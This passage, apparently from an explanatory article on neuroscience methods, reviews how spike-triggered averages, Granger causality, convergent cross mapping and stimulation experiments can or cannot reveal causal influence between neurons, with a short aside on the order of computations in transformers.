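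This is good evidence that population coupling partly measures how much the local network affects a neuron. The researchers used light to change the population's activity and measured the neuron's response, so the experiment doesn't show how much the neuron affects the network. A chorister, or strongly coupled neuron, could receive many connections and still have little influence on its neighbours.

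Okun and colleagues described coupling as a fixed property of the cell that does not depend on the stimulus. *Population Coupling of V1 and V4 Neurons* (2026) qualifies this with evidence from macaque visual cortex. Cortical columns switch spontaneously between periods of vigorous and faint firing. Around these switches, some neurons that were soloists on average behaved like choristers, and some choristers behaved like soloists. A single coupling value can therefore miss large changes in how a neuron's firing relates to the activity around it.

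### When an average merges two patterns

An average can also show a pattern that never occurs. Suppose four regions have two patterns of activity. Regions 1 and 2 are active in one pattern, and regions 3 and 4 in the other. Each pattern is present 10% of the time, they never overlap, and no region is active otherwise. A neuron fires equally often in both patterns and never outside them.

| | Region 1 | Region 2 | Region 3 | Region 4 |
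|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity at half of the spikes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Activity at the other half | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Average at a spike | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average over the whole recording | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Event-triggered average | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The event-triggered average suggests a neuron that fires when all four regions are moderately active together, but this never happens.

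Clustering the individual events reveals the mistake. K-means, a common method, starts with a chosen number of trial patterns and assigns each event to the most similar one. It then replaces each trial pattern with the average of its assigned events, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. With two clusters, it should recover the two real patterns here. A covariance analysis would also show them, because regions 1 and 3 are never active at the same spike.

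Jia, Xing and colleagues (2021), in *Dissecting cascade computational components in spiking neural networks*, used a simulation to show the benefit of sorting events. Four model retinal cells, each responding to a different part of a random image, sent spikes to one target neuron. The average image before the target's spikes blended all four receptive fields. Jia and colleagues recovered the four fields separately by representing each image as a weighted mixture of a few component patterns. They could also sort the target's spikes by which input had mainly caused them. The simulation favoured this method because the images were random and the number of components matched the number of input cells.

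Brain recordings rarely separate into clear groups. Xiao and colleagues examined 3,779 spikes from one cortical neuron and found that the cortical activity around individual spikes varied greatly but formed no natural clusters. When they divided the spikes into four groups anyway, the groups had clearly different average maps, only one of which resembled the overall average. These differences alone are weak evidence for four distinct patterns, because k-means and similar methods will divide even a smooth range of activity into as many groups as the user requests.

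The researchers then compared each group with similar cortical activity from the whole recording and subtracted the average of that activity. The remaining maps looked much like one another and like the neuron's overall average. The researchers concluded that the overall average had not hidden separate networks, and they described what remained as the single cell's contribution.

The comparison supports the overall map as a summary of the cortical activity that typically accompanies the neuron's firing. But the same remainder would appear if the neuron followed one shared state while other patterns came and went independently, because within each group it would still fire more often when that state was strong. The "contribution" in this sense differs from the change that silencing the neuron would cause.

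Other evidence suggests that neurons commonly take part in several patterns. *Sleep reveals dynamics integrating and segregating movement and stimulus representations in V1* (2026) used recordings from non-REM sleep to divide activity in the visual cortex into three sets of patterns. Every neuron took part in all three sets, though individual neurons were more involved in some than in others. An average over all of a neuron's spikes weights these patterns by how often the neuron fires in each, so the average can change when the animal's condition changes, even if the patterns don't.

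### Shifted and shuffled spikes

Researchers use several controls to check that a map is real and to narrow down what produces it. A neuron that receives input from the cortex but has no outgoing connections can't influence the cortex. If such a neuron's map would pass a control, that control can't establish influence on the cortex.

The simplest control removes the timing relationship between the spikes and the rest of the activity. Xiao and colleagues averaged cortical images around random times as well as around real spikes. This control was particularly important for their maps because they kept each pixel's highest value over a two-second window, and the highest value of a noisy signal is usually above average even when the signal is unrelated to the spikes.

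Comparing against random times may still make chance patterns look rarer than they are, because real spikes often come in bursts and many of them sample nearly the same cortical activity. Shifting the whole spike sequence, as Schwartz and colleagues recommend, is a better check for chance alignment because it keeps the bursts intact. The listening neuron would pass this check, since its spikes occur at particular moments in cortical activity.

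Other shuffles move spikes between neurons or times while keeping selected totals fixed. *Topology of synaptic connectivity constrains neuronal stimulus representation*, a study of a simulated cortical circuit, used two such shuffles to judge which neurons were soloists or choristers. One preserved only the population's firing rate, and the other preserved each neuron's rate. If a difference in coupling disappears under the second shuffle, the neurons' average rates alone can't explain it.

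Okun and colleagues used a stricter shuffle that kept each neuron's average rate and the population's overall activity. One way to do this is to swap spikes between two neurons that fire at different times. If neuron 1 fires only in time bin A and neuron 2 only in bin B, the swap makes neuron 1 fire in B and neuron 2 in A. Each neuron and each bin keeps the same number of spikes. After the shuffle, neighbouring neurons no longer differed in population coupling. The original differences therefore depended on which neurons fired at which moments, not just on how often they fired. The result doesn't show whether a neuron followed moments of high population activity or helped to create them.

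### Held-out data

Another check is to compare maps made from different sets of spikes. Xiao and colleagues found that pairs of maps made from 256 spikes each had an average correlation of 0.97, and that maps from odd-numbered and even-numbered spikes were similar.

The agreement between the maps from odd and even spikes is weaker evidence than it looks, because the spikes were not independent samples. The neuron with 3,779 spikes fired about 12 times a second during a recording of roughly 5.2 minutes. Each spike was paired with six seconds of images, so successive spikes shared almost all of their images, and the recording could fit only 52 non-overlapping windows. Odd and even spikes would give similar maps even if a random shift between the spikes and the images had removed any real relation between the neuron and the cortex.

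A better test holds out a continuous block of time, separated from the rest of the data by a gap long enough to prevent overlap, or uses a recording from another day. Agreement then shows that the pattern recurs and isn't an accident of one recording. The listening neuron would pass this test too, because its relation to the shared state may be extremely reliable.

### Subtracting the population mean

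If the activity of all units in the network rises and falls together, researchers can subtract the average across units at each moment before making the map. Xiao and colleagues removed global fluctuations this way when making their imaging-only maps. The subtraction removes a shared state completely only if every unit's activity changes with it by the same amount.

Suppose three regions rise by 2, 1 and 0 units around a spike because they differ in sensitivity to the same state. Their mean rise is 1, and subtracting it leaves +1, 0 and −1. The map now appears to show a specific link to the first region and suppression of the third, which didn't change. Subtracting the mean could also leave the effects of a second shared state intact if that state raises some regions and lowers others, because it would have little effect on the mean.

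The subtraction can also remove real influence. If the trigger neuron excited every region equally, its effect would be part of the mean and would disappear from the map, so the absence of a pattern doesn't rule out influence. A pattern that remains is evidence that a single uniform fluctuation isn't the whole explanation, but it doesn't establish that the neuron influenced other regions.

### Movement, arousal and blood flow

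Movement is an obvious shared state in awake animals. Xiao and colleagues filmed the mice's faces and forepaws and repeated the analysis using only spikes from quiet periods. They left out the first and last ten seconds of each period to avoid the effects of nearby movement. For the 31 neurons compared, the averages had peaks that did not differ significantly from those of averages made with all spikes. Visible movement therefore seems to have contributed little to these maps, although a test of 31 neurons could miss a modest effect.

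An animal can become more or less alert without moving, so analyzing only periods when it is still does not remove changes in arousal. Researchers can use pupil size as a proxy for alertness and compare only spikes that occurred when the pupil was a similar size. This rules out differences that pupil size tracks, but other changes in brain state could still confound the comparison.

These adjustments also affect neurons unequally. Okun and colleagues found that strongly coupled neurons responded more to behavioural factors such as the intention to move. *Strong neuron-to-body coupling implies weak neuron-to-neuron coupling in motor cortex* (Kells, Gautam and colleagues, 2019) reports that neurons closely tied to body movement tended to be weakly tied to other neurons. So removing the effect of movement may change one neuron's map substantially and its neighbour's very little.

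Blood flow can also distort imaging, because blood absorbs light and can make active tissue look darker. Xiao and colleagues repeated their procedure in six mice whose neurons contained a fluorescent protein that does not respond to calcium, and found no clear maps. Correcting for blood volume in the other mice changed the peak signals by at most about a tenth. *Mesotrode allows chronic simultaneous mesoscale cortical imaging* (2023), which applied the method to longer-term recordings in awake mice, used reflected green light to make a similar correction. These checks make it likely that the maps reflect neural activity. They do not show that a neuron influences the cortex, because the listening neuron's map would also reflect neural activity, even though deleting its spikes would leave the cortex unchanged.

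## Lead and lag between motor cortex and muscle

Xiao and colleagues' cortical maps covered several seconds, long enough for signals to cross the brain many times. Timing is more informative between motor cortex and arm muscles, because researchers know roughly how long a signal takes to get from one to the other. Some motor cortex neurons send fibres to the spinal cord, where they connect to motoneurons, the cells that make muscles contract. If such a neuron helps to drive a muscle, the muscle's electrical activity should rise a few milliseconds after the neuron spikes. If the rise starts sooner than the fastest route allows, it must have another source.

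Fetz, Cheney and German (1976), in *Corticomotoneuronal connections of precentral cells detected by post-spike averages of EMG activity*, pointed out that a neuron and a muscle that are active during the same movement need not be connected. An earlier experiment had shown that rewarding monkeys for separating a neuron's activity from a muscle's could change even the most consistent correlations between the two.

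### Averaging muscle activity around cortical spikes

Fetz and Cheney (1980), in *Postspike Facilitation of Forelimb Muscle Activity by Primate Corticomotoneuronal Cells*, recorded single neurons while macaques bent and straightened their wrists against a spring-like load. With each neuron, they recorded five or six muscles active in the same movement. A muscle's electrical signal swings above and below zero and would partly cancel when averaged, so Fetz and Cheney made every value positive. They then took the signal from 5 milliseconds before each spike to 25 milliseconds after it, in steps of a quarter of a millisecond, averaged it across at least 2,000 spikes, and looked for a rise above the level just before the spike.

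The averages need thousands of spikes because one cortical spike has a small effect. A motoneuron fires when its voltage reaches a threshold, and a cortical spike raises that voltage briefly by a height h. If the motoneuron is firing steadily f times a second and its voltage climbs towards the threshold at a rate v, the chance that a randomly timed cortical spike makes it fire is about

p = h · f / v

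With h at 100 microvolts, f at 20 per second and v at 0.5 volts per second, p is 0.004. By this estimate, 2,000 cortical spikes would trigger the motoneuron about eight times.

Fetz and Cheney made 2,083 averages of muscle activity from 370 neurons. In 18% of them, the activity rose after the spike and then fell, a pattern called *post-spike facilitation*. On average, the rise began 6.7 milliseconds after the spike and peaked at 10.2 milliseconds. Another 78% showed nothing related to the spike, and 4% had complex features that began before the spike or within 3 milliseconds of it.

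A movement raises the activity of neurons and muscles together, but this rise lasts much longer than a brief bump, so it appears as a steady slope in a 30-millisecond average. Similar bumps appeared in averages made only from spikes that occurred while the monkey held its wrist still, so the start of a movement did not produce them.

The averages were also much more selective than coactivation, since most of the muscles active with each neuron showed no facilitation. *Partial reconstruction of muscle activity from a pruned network* (2007) found that, during finger and wrist movements, how closely a neuron's activity resembled a muscle's was unrelated to the strength of the spike-triggered effect.

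### The expected delay and the narrow peak

Fetz and Cheney estimated the shortest possible delay by adding the times for each part of the route. The fastest fibres take about 1.0 millisecond to carry a spike from the cortex to the neck, the connection to the motoneuron adds 0.3 milliseconds, and conduction from there to the muscle takes at least 2.5 milliseconds. The total is 3.8 milliseconds, and nearly all the rises started later than that.

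A muscle response that starts late enough after a cortical neuron's spike could come from a direct connection, but the timing doesn't prove it, because a route through an extra neuron, or relay, can take nearly the same time. Some cortical neurons suppress muscles, probably through relays. *Patterns of facilitation and suppression of antagonist forelimb muscles* reports that this suppression began 7.4 milliseconds after the spike on average, only 0.7 milliseconds later than facilitation. In Fetz and Cheney's data, the onset times of facilitation had a standard deviation of 2.9 milliseconds, so a single onset time can't show whether a relay was involved.

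The size and width of the rise also help indicate whether a connection is direct. Suppose each connection in a two-step route raises the next cell's chance of firing by 0.004. A cortical spike then triggers the motoneuron with a probability of 0.004 × 0.004, or about once in 60,000 spikes, which is too rare to show up in an average of a few thousand. The rise would also be wider, because the timing varies at both steps. Fetz and Cheney therefore took strong, brief rises as probable signs of direct connections. They acknowledged that many relays in parallel, or relays with stronger connections, could produce a larger effect than this.

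Cheney and Fetz also stimulated the motor cortex with single weak electrical pulses. In *Comparable Patterns of Muscle Facilitation Evoked by Individual Corticomotoneuronal (CM) Cells* (1985), they compared the effects of these pulses with the averages and found similar patterns across muscles. This supports the idea that the recorded sites have outputs to those muscles. But a pulse can also excite neighbouring cells, so it does not isolate the recorded neuron's effect.

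### Neurons that fire in synchrony

The main objection to this reading concerns neurons that fire at nearly the same time. Suppose neuron A has no connection to a muscle but tends to fire together with neuron B, which does. Muscle activity will then rise around A's spikes because of B. If M_B(τ) is the rise caused by B's spikes, and k(u) is the extra chance that B fires u milliseconds after A, the rise around A's spikes is

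M_A(τ) = Σᵤ k(u) · M_B(τ − u)

This calculation spreads B's effect over the range of times between the two neurons' spikes. The resulting rise is wider than B's own, and it can start too early to be a direct effect of A, because B sometimes fires before A.

Smith and Fetz (1989), in *Effects of synchrony between primate corticomotoneuronal cells on post-spike facilitation of muscles*, measured how much synchrony between neurons contributes to apparent muscle facilitation. In a monkey performing a wrist task, 35% of 217 pairs of neurons showed some synchrony. Fifteen neurons had no facilitation effects of their own even though they fired in synchrony with neurons that facilitated muscles, so the synchrony in those pairs was too weak to create a clear false effect.

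They also examined two neurons that facilitated the same finger muscle. When they recomputed each neuron's average without the excess synchronous spikes, the facilitation fell from 12.76% to 12.71% for one neuron and from 6.3% to 5.6% for the other. A broad, shallow rise from about 0 to 20 milliseconds matched the shape that synchrony should produce, but the sharp peak between 6 and 10 milliseconds did not.

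But removing one partner's spikes leaves the effects of the others. Smith and Fetz estimated that 10 to 20 cortical neurons connect to each forelimb motoneuron. If every pair in such a group were as synchronous as the connected pairs in their study, each spike from one neuron would come with 0.6 to 1.2 extra spikes from the rest. Together, these extra spikes could have about as large an effect as the neuron's own spike, although spread over a longer time.

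Synchrony may also be most common between neurons that share a target muscle, where it inflates the averages most. In *Synaptic Linkages Between Corticomotoneuronal Cells Affecting Forelimb Muscles in Behaving Primates* (2009), Smith and Fetz compared 12 pairs of neurons in which both cells affected muscles. All five pairs with a central peak of synchrony shared at least one target muscle, while the six pairs with no detectable correlation facilitated no muscle in common.

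Baker and Lemon (1998), in *Computer-Simulation of Post-Spike Facilitation in Spike-Triggered Averages of Rectified EMG*, tested the objection in a model where they knew every connection. They simulated a group of cortical neurons, some of them connected to a pool of 103 motoneurons, and synchronised a subset. The averages showed facilitation for every cortical neuron, including those with no connection to the motoneurons. Synchrony could double the effect for a connected neuron.

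Even averages over 10,000 spikes were too noisy for onset time to separate connected from unconnected neurons. The width of the peak at half its height did separate them, even when Baker and Lemon changed the shape of the muscle signals or the tightness of the synchrony. They proposed that a width below 7 milliseconds reliably indicates a direct connection. In real recordings from macaques, 74% of the facilitation effects met this criterion.

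In practice, however, these effects form a continuum. Schieber and Rivlis (2005), in *A Continuum From Pure to Synchrony Effects in Motor Cortex Spike-Triggered Averages*, recorded from three monkeys making separate finger and wrist movements. They classed an effect as "pure" if it began more than 5 milliseconds after the spike and was less than 9 milliseconds wide at half height, and counted all others as synchrony effects. They found no natural gap between the classes in onset time, width, or the two combined. Synchrony effects were generally larger than pure ones, and many neurons had pure effects on some muscles and synchrony effects on others.

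The choice of cutoff therefore matters, because a rise that starts at 6 milliseconds and is 8 milliseconds wide passes Schieber and Rivlis's test but fails Baker and Lemon's. A broad rise can also combine a direct effect with a contribution from other neurons, so failing the width test is not evidence that the neuron has no influence. Ranking neurons by the size of their effects would be worse, because it would tend to favour neurons whose apparent effects come from synchrony with other neurons.

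The amount of synchrony may also depend on experience. *Training and Synchrony in the Motor System* (Schieber, 2002) compared two monkeys trained for more than five years with one trained for less than a year. The highly trained monkeys had a higher ratio of synchrony effects to pure effects, but electrical stimulation had generally similar effects in all three animals. This suggests that a correlational map can change while the output pathways stay much the same. However, the study compared only three monkeys, and the highly trained pair performed 12 movements while the third monkey performed six.

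### How a lead can mislead

Researchers could test the muscle averages against a known route with a known delay. Most correlational maps of neural networks have no such standard, and at least four things can make unit X appear to lead unit Y in a way that misleads researchers about which unit influences the other.

A common driver may reach the two units after different delays. If it takes 5 milliseconds to reach X and 15 milliseconds to reach Y, X will lead by 10 milliseconds, just as it might if X drove Y. The bystander A in the worked example led C for this reason. The strength of the correlation does not distinguish a common driver from a causal influence either. *Motif Statistics and Spike Correlations in Neuronal Networks* (Hu, Trousdale and colleagues, 2013) found that average correlations in simulated networks of excitatory neurons tended to rise both when more neurons sent input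 to two others and when more neurons influenced each other through an intermediary.

A slow measurement can reverse the apparent order of activity. Suppose Y drives X with a delay of 20 milliseconds. If an electrode records X immediately but a calcium signal shows Y's activity only after 100 milliseconds, X will appear to lead by 80 milliseconds.

In a feedback loop, which unit leads is partly arbitrary. Suppose X excites Y after 10 milliseconds and Y excites X after 30, so the cycle repeats every 40 milliseconds. Y's activity then peaks 30 milliseconds before each X spike and 10 milliseconds after it. Picking the peak nearer the spike makes X the leader, although each unit drives the other.

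Units that receive identical input can fire at different times if their thresholds differ. If the input rises from zero by 1 every 10 milliseconds, a neuron with a threshold of 2 fires after 20 milliseconds and one with a threshold of 5 fires after 50. The first leads by 30 milliseconds, but silencing it would not affect the second. In an artificial network, the researcher often chooses the threshold above which a unit counts as firing, and that choice may create the lead.

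Coarse time bins can create the opposite problem by hiding a real lead. If Y fires 6 milliseconds after X and the bins are 10 milliseconds long, both spikes fall in the same bin 40% of the time. Fetz and Cheney used quarter-millisecond steps, which were short enough to show when a rise began relative to the conduction delay.

### Granger causality and leader-follower sorting

To apply Granger causality, one fits a model that predicts Y from Y's past, then a second model that also uses X's past. If σ²₁ and σ²₂ are the variances of the two models' prediction errors, a common measure is

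G = ln(σ²₁ / σ²₂)

If adding X reduces the error variance from 1.0 to 0.8, G is 0.22. If adding X doesn't reduce it, G is zero. Versions for spikes predict the chance of a spike at each moment instead of a continuous signal. The method doesn't attribute to X a rhythm that Y's own past already explains. It can test both directions and include other recorded units as predictors, which helps if one of them drives both X and Y.

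*Quantifying spike train synchrony and directionality* (Kreuz, 2025) reviews leader-follower sorting, which uses the order of individual spikes. The method first matches spikes from different units. Two spikes match if the time between them is less than half of the shortest gap between either spike and its neighbours from the same unit. This time limit adapts to the firing rate, so the user doesn't have to choose a fixed one. The method then marks which spike in each matched pair came first, orders the units from leader to follower, and measures how consistent that order is.

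The sorting reduces many pairwise lags to one ranking and shows whether the ranking is reliable. But the order can be perfectly consistent even when none of the ranked signals influences another. The table applies both methods to the examples above, assuming nobody recorded the common driver or the shared input.

| Example | Actual influence | Granger causality | Leader-follower sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
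| Common driver | None between X and Y | X predicts Y | X leads |
| Slow signal | Y drives X | X predicts Y | X leads, if Y's firing times come from the slow signal |
| Perfectly regular loop | Each drives the other | Neither improves prediction of the other | X leads |
| Different thresholds | None between X and Y | X predicts Y | X leads |
| Coarse bins | X drives Y | Misses effects within a bin | X leads, if exact spike times are available |

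In the regular loop, Granger causality misses real influence because each unit's own past already predicts its next spike exactly. If the timing were somewhat irregular, the method could show that each unit helps predict the other. Sorting still ranks X first because its 20-millisecond matching window includes Y's spike 10 milliseconds after X's but excludes the one 30 milliseconds before.

### Silencing two motor areas in mice

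In *Hierarchy in influence but not firing patterns among forelimb motor cortices*, Saiki-Ishikawa, Agrios and colleagues compared these predictive methods with an intervention. They studied the premotor and primary motor areas that control a mouse's forelimb. Neuroscientists commonly think the premotor area plans movements and the primary area carries them out, so they expect the premotor area to influence the primary area more than the reverse.

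The mice reached for water at one of four spouts while electrodes recorded the premotor and primary motor areas at once. Activity began to change earlier in the premotor area. The researchers also split the activity into patterns that the two areas shared, with some delay between them. Among patterns with a reliable delay, the premotor area led by a median of 18 milliseconds, although the primary area led in some.

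To measure influence, they silenced one area with a 50-millisecond flash of light at the start of a reach and recorded the other. Silencing the premotor area reduced firing in the primary area more, and for longer, than the reverse. The average change was larger whether they measured it over 25, 50 or 100 milliseconds.

The researchers then tested how well firing in each area predicted later firing in the other. They used 10,000 pairs of neurons, one from each area, and delays of up to 30 milliseconds. To control for chance, they repeated the calculation with the spike sequences shifted in time. They applied Granger causality and two other measures, transfer entropy and convergent cross mapping, which make different assumptions about how one signal might help predict another.

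All three measures gave nearly the same results in both directions. Some pairs predicted each other better than chance, so the methods were detecting a relationship, but it did not reflect the unequal effects of silencing. Using only the 300 milliseconds before each reach gave the same result.

This may be partly because the firing patterns in the two areas were very similar. On average, more than 80% of the activity in each area belonged to patterns whose time courses correlated above 0.94 with those of patterns in the other. Shifting one area's activity by up to 30 milliseconds in either direction barely changed the match.

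Saiki-Ishikawa and colleagues also built a network model, which suggested that the areas could affect each other unequally even if they send each other similar input. The primary area's local circuits may depend more on the input they receive, so losing it would affect that area much more.

The 18-millisecond lead was in the same direction as the stronger influence, but it does not measure how strong that influence was. The comparison is also limited because each silencing experiment used only three mice, and the light covered all of the premotor area but only most of the primary area, which could account for part of the difference. The predictions also concerned pairs of neurons, while the light silenced whole populations. Still, the experiment gives a clear reason not to treat equal predictive scores as evidence of equal influence.

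### What "earlier" means in artificial networks

Artificial networks have no conduction delays of the kind that Fetz and Cheney used, so which activity counts as earlier depends on the order of the network's calculations.

A recurrent network feeds its activity at one time step back into itself at the next. In a simple one-layer version, a unit at step 10 can affect other units at step 11 or later, but not at step 10. A direct connection takes one step, so a lead of one step is compatible with a direct effect, while an effect that takes longer must involve intermediate units or memory within units. Because activity keeps circulating, common drivers and feedback loops can make leads and lags misleading, much as they do in a brain.

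Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or parts of words) and process each token position through a stack of layers. A mechanism called attention lets each position use information from earlier positions but not later ones. While the model processes a fixed text, one unit can therefore affect another only if the first is in an earlier layer and at the same or an earlier position.

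Token order alone doesn't show whether one unit can affect another. In a fixed text, a unit in layer 10 at the third token cannot affect a unit in layer 5 at the eighth token, even though it comes five tokens earlier. If their activity is correlated, both probably depend on something earlier in the text. The one exception is when the model writes text. Each token it produces becomes part of its input, so activity in a late layer can affect early layers at later positions through the chosen token.

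Layer order rules out influence from later layers on earlier ones, but it does not show that an earlier unit influences a later one. Each layer in a transformer typically adds its output to a running total that all later layers receive, so a unit in layer 2 can affect layers 5 and 10 separately. If it drives one unit in each, the layer 5 unit's activity may predict the layer 10 unit's activity on every input, even if nothing in layer 10 uses the signal from layer 5.

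## Predicting the effect of stimulation from recordings alone

Recordings can rule out many possible wirings even when they can't identify the right one. Reid, Headley and colleagues (2019), in *Advancing functional connectivity research from association to causation*, give an example with three units. If C's activity correlates with A's and with B's, but A and B don't correlate with each other, then A and B probably both affect C. A chain running through C, or a common driver of all three, would normally make A and B correlate.

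The best evidence for correlational maps comes from studies that use them to predict the effects of stimulating the network. One of these studies used convergent cross mapping, a method that failed to detect the unequal influence between the mouse motor areas.

### Reconstructing a driver from the unit it drives

In *Predicting the effect of micro-stimulation on macaque prefrontal activity*, Nejatbakhsh, Fumarola and colleagues (2023) recorded from the prefrontal cortex of two awake monkeys sitting in the dark. Their array had 96 electrodes spread over an area 4 millimetres square. Each electrode picked up spikes from a small cluster of nearby neurons, so a "unit" in this study is a cluster.

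Where Granger causality uses X's past to predict Y, convergent cross mapping tries to reconstruct X from Y, because a unit that X drives should carry a trace of X. Suppose Y keeps a running total of X's activity:

Y(t + 1) = Y(t) + X(t)

If Y is a running total of X, subtracting one value of Y from the next gives X exactly. But X's recent activity isn't enough to reconstruct Y, because Y also depends on the starting total. If we can reconstruct X from Y but not Y from X, that suggests X drives Y.

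For each pair of electrodes, a source and a possible target, the procedure has four steps.

1. Describe the target's state at each moment by a list of its recent activity, [y(t), y(t − τ), …, y(t − (d − 1)τ)]. Here d is the number of values and τ is the time between them.
2. Find other moments when this list looked similar, and use the source's activity at those moments to estimate its activity now.
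3. Correlate the estimates with the source's real activity, using data held out from the fitting. A higher correlation means a stronger "causal flow" from source to target.
4. Repeat the calculation on artificial recordings to see how high the correlation gets by chance. The researchers made these by jumping at random between moments when the activity was in nearly the same state, which keeps its typical patterns but breaks the causal relationship.

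The method can fail when units follow each other too closely. If Y copied X one step later, we could reconstruct each from the other and couldn't tell the direction of influence. The same would happen if X and Y both copied a shared state.

Nejatbakhsh and colleagues tested the method in a simulated network where three units drove 100 others and received no input from them. Stimulating a unit affected only the units to which it had significant causal flow. They then added noise to the 100 driven units. When the noise was the same in every unit, and so acted as a common input, the estimates stayed reliable until the noise varied more than the signal, and became unusable once it varied about three times as much. When the noise was independent in each unit, the estimates were still informative with noise that varied ten times as much as the signal.

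### Stimulating the monkeys' cortex

The researchers then stimulated one electrode at a time with a 120-millisecond train of pulses, too weak to make the monkey move its eyes. At each of the other electrodes, they compared spike counts in the 200 milliseconds before and after the train. They measured the effect as the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions of counts, which gives the size of the change in activity but not its direction.

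In both monkeys, pairs of electrodes with a detectable stimulation effect had stronger causal flow at rest than pairs without one. For a given stimulated electrode, the sites with significant causal flow also changed more than the other sites. Causal flow and stimulation effects both tended to weaken with distance, so distance alone would have predicted the effects to some extent, but the relationship remained after the researchers controlled for distance.

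In simulated networks, causal flow had a correlation of 0.50 with the size of the stimulation effect and accounted for about a quarter of its variation. Granger causality had a correlation of 0.32 and accounted for about a tenth. In the monkeys, neither Granger causality nor four related measures consistently identified the affected sites in both animals.

This is a success for a map made from recordings alone, but it is less clear that the map captured the direction of influence. The five alternatives did not include a plain correlation, and the test compared how strongly different sites responded to the same source. A measure that treats both directions alike could do well on that test, which may be why the method worked here but not in the mice. The stimulation also excites a cluster of neurons, and sometimes fibres passing through from elsewhere, so the experiment doesn't isolate the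 influence of any single neuron.

*Spontaneous Dynamics Predict the Effects of Targeted Intervention in Hippocampal Neuronal Cultures* later reported a similar result in a dish of neurons. The experiment stimulated sites one by one and mapped the whole network's response to each. The sites fell into groups, and stimulation in one group spread little to the others. Short recordings of spontaneous activity predicted these groups and the local connections.

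### Separating common input from direct connection

Convergent cross mapping considers two units at a time, so it can't directly account for a third that affects both. Chen and Yang (2024), in *Maximum Caliber Infers Effective Coupling and Response from Spiking Networks*, proposed a method that follows all the recorded neurons together. It slides a 20-millisecond window along the recording and marks each neuron 1 if it has spiked within the window and 0 if it hasn't. Three neurons therefore have eight joint states, from 000 to 111. The method measures how long the network spends in each state and how often it moves from one to another, which gives a rate for each move:

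R(x → y) = number of moves from x to y / total time in x

The effect of neuron 2 on neuron 1, with neuron 3 silent, is

w = ln [R(010 → 110) / R(000 → 100)]

Suppose neuron 1 fires 5 times a second when the other two are silent, and 10 times a second when neuron 2 has just fired. Then w is ln(10/5), or about 0.69. A negative value indicates inhibition.

The method is named after the maximum caliber principle, which selects the model that adds the least information to a neutral starting model while reproducing the measured statistics of a process over time. If those statistics include the time spent in every state and every move between states, the selected model moves between states at the measured rates.

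Suppose neuron 1 is a common input that drives neurons 2 and 3, which are not connected to each other. Neuron 3 becomes active 5 times a second when neuron 1 is silent and 20 times a second when neuron 1 is active, whatever neuron 2 is doing. With neuron 1 silent, the method compares neuron 3's rate when neuron 2 is active with its rate when neuron 2 is silent. Both are 5, so the inferred effect of neuron 2 on neuron 3 is ln(5/5), or zero.

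Suppose nobody recorded neuron 1, which is active 10% of the time when neuron 2 is silent and 50% of the time when neuron 2 is active. Neuron 3's average rate is then 6.5 per second when neuron 2 is silent and 12.5 per second when it is active. The method infers an effect of ln(12.5/6.5), or 0.65, which looks like a strong excitatory connection. Like the adjustment formula, the method can remove the effect of a common driver only if someone has recorded that driver.

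Chen and Yang tested the method on about 100 seconds of simulated spikes from circuits of three integrate-and-fire neurons, each with random noise in its voltage. In the common-input circuit, the firing of neurons 2 and 3 was closely correlated, but the method inferred a much smaller coupling between them than for the true connections. In a chain where neuron 1 drove neuron 2 and neuron 2 drove neuron 3, the method identified the two direct connections and found none from neuron 1 to neuron 3.

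The method tolerates some missing neurons. Chen and Yang recorded three neurons from a network of five and still recovered the signs and relative strengths of the connections when the hidden neurons' connections were about half as strong as the observed ones. The time window also has to match how long a spike's effect lasts. Windows that were too short biased the results towards inhibition.

The larger problem is the amount of data needed. N neurons have N × 2^N possible moves between states, which is 24 for three neurons, 160 for five and 10,240 for ten. To estimate the rates reliably, the recording has to include enough visits to the relevant states, and states with several neurons active at once are usually the rarest.

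Chen and Yang also applied the method to ganglion cells from a salamander retina shown a randomly moving bar. In one group of three cells, two appeared to excite each other and inhibit the third, but they note that ganglion cells are unlikely to connect directly to one another. Widening the window to 150 milliseconds produced more excitatory couplings, which they suggest may come from the slowly changing stimulus or from earlier processing in the retina. The bar is an outside influence shared by the recorded cells, so these couplings are weak evidence of what stimulating one cell would do to another.

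### Networks with the same activity and different wiring

Recording every unit doesn't guarantee a correct prediction of the effect of stimulation either. Zhang (2025), in *Enhancing the causal predictive power in recurrent network models of neural dynamics*, trained a recurrent network of 200 units on a task that required a decision after a delay. Zhang then trained other 200-unit networks, called twins, to copy the original's behaviour and the activity of each of its units. The twins copied both almost perfectly under normal task conditions. But when the original and a twin received the same pattern of stimulation across their units, their activity diverged drastically.

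The twins had different connections from the original, and the recorded activity had not varied enough to reveal the difference. Two linear networks with two units each show how this can happen. In network 1, each unit keeps 90% of its own activity at the next step and has no effect on the other. In network 2, each unit's next value is 45% of its own activity plus 45% of the other's. If the two units are always equally active, both networks produce the same recordings, because 0.9 equals 0.45 + 0.45.

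| Stimulation (unit 1, unit 2) | Effect at the next step in network 1 | Effect at the next step in network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | +0.9, +0.9 | +0.9, +0.9 |
| +1, 0 | +0.9, 0 | +0.45, +0.45 |
| +1, −1 | +0.9, −0.9 | 0, 0 |

A model fitted to these recordings would predict the effect of stimulating both units by the same amount, but it could be wrong about whether unit 1 affects unit 2. If each unit also received independent noise, unit 1 would sometimes be more active than unit 2, and the activity at the next step would show which network had produced the recording.

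Zhang restored the agreement by changing the stimulation instead of the networks. Zhang fitted much smaller models to the activity and found that the original and all the twins shared the same low-rank connectivity, a simple wiring pattern that acts on a few combinations of units. Stimulation aligned with this pattern had highly consistent effects across the networks. In the two-unit example, aligned stimulation corresponds to raising both units equally.

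*High-dimensional dynamics in low-dimensional networks* (2025) shows mathematically that strongly low-rank networks close to a stable equilibrium suppress stimulation along the main directions of their wiring. In such networks, the stimulation whose effect is easiest to predict could also have one of the weakest effects. Zhang concludes that low-dimensional activity uniquely determines the low-rank wiring, but finding that wiring may not be straightforward. *Identifying Connectivity Distributions from Neural Dynamics Using Flows* (Kim, Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard methods for training low-rank networks can recover spurious structure unrelated to the underlying dynamics.

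Models fitted to recordings from real brains can also fail to predict the effects of stimulation. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* matched the units of recurrent networks one-to-one with recorded cells, then tested the networks on stimulation they had not seen during fitting. Generic networks generalised poorly. Adding biological constraints, such as separate excitatory and inhibitory neurons, supplied information about the wiring that the activity alone had not provided, and improved some of the predictions, including those for recordings from mice.

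### Fluctuations from inside or outside a network

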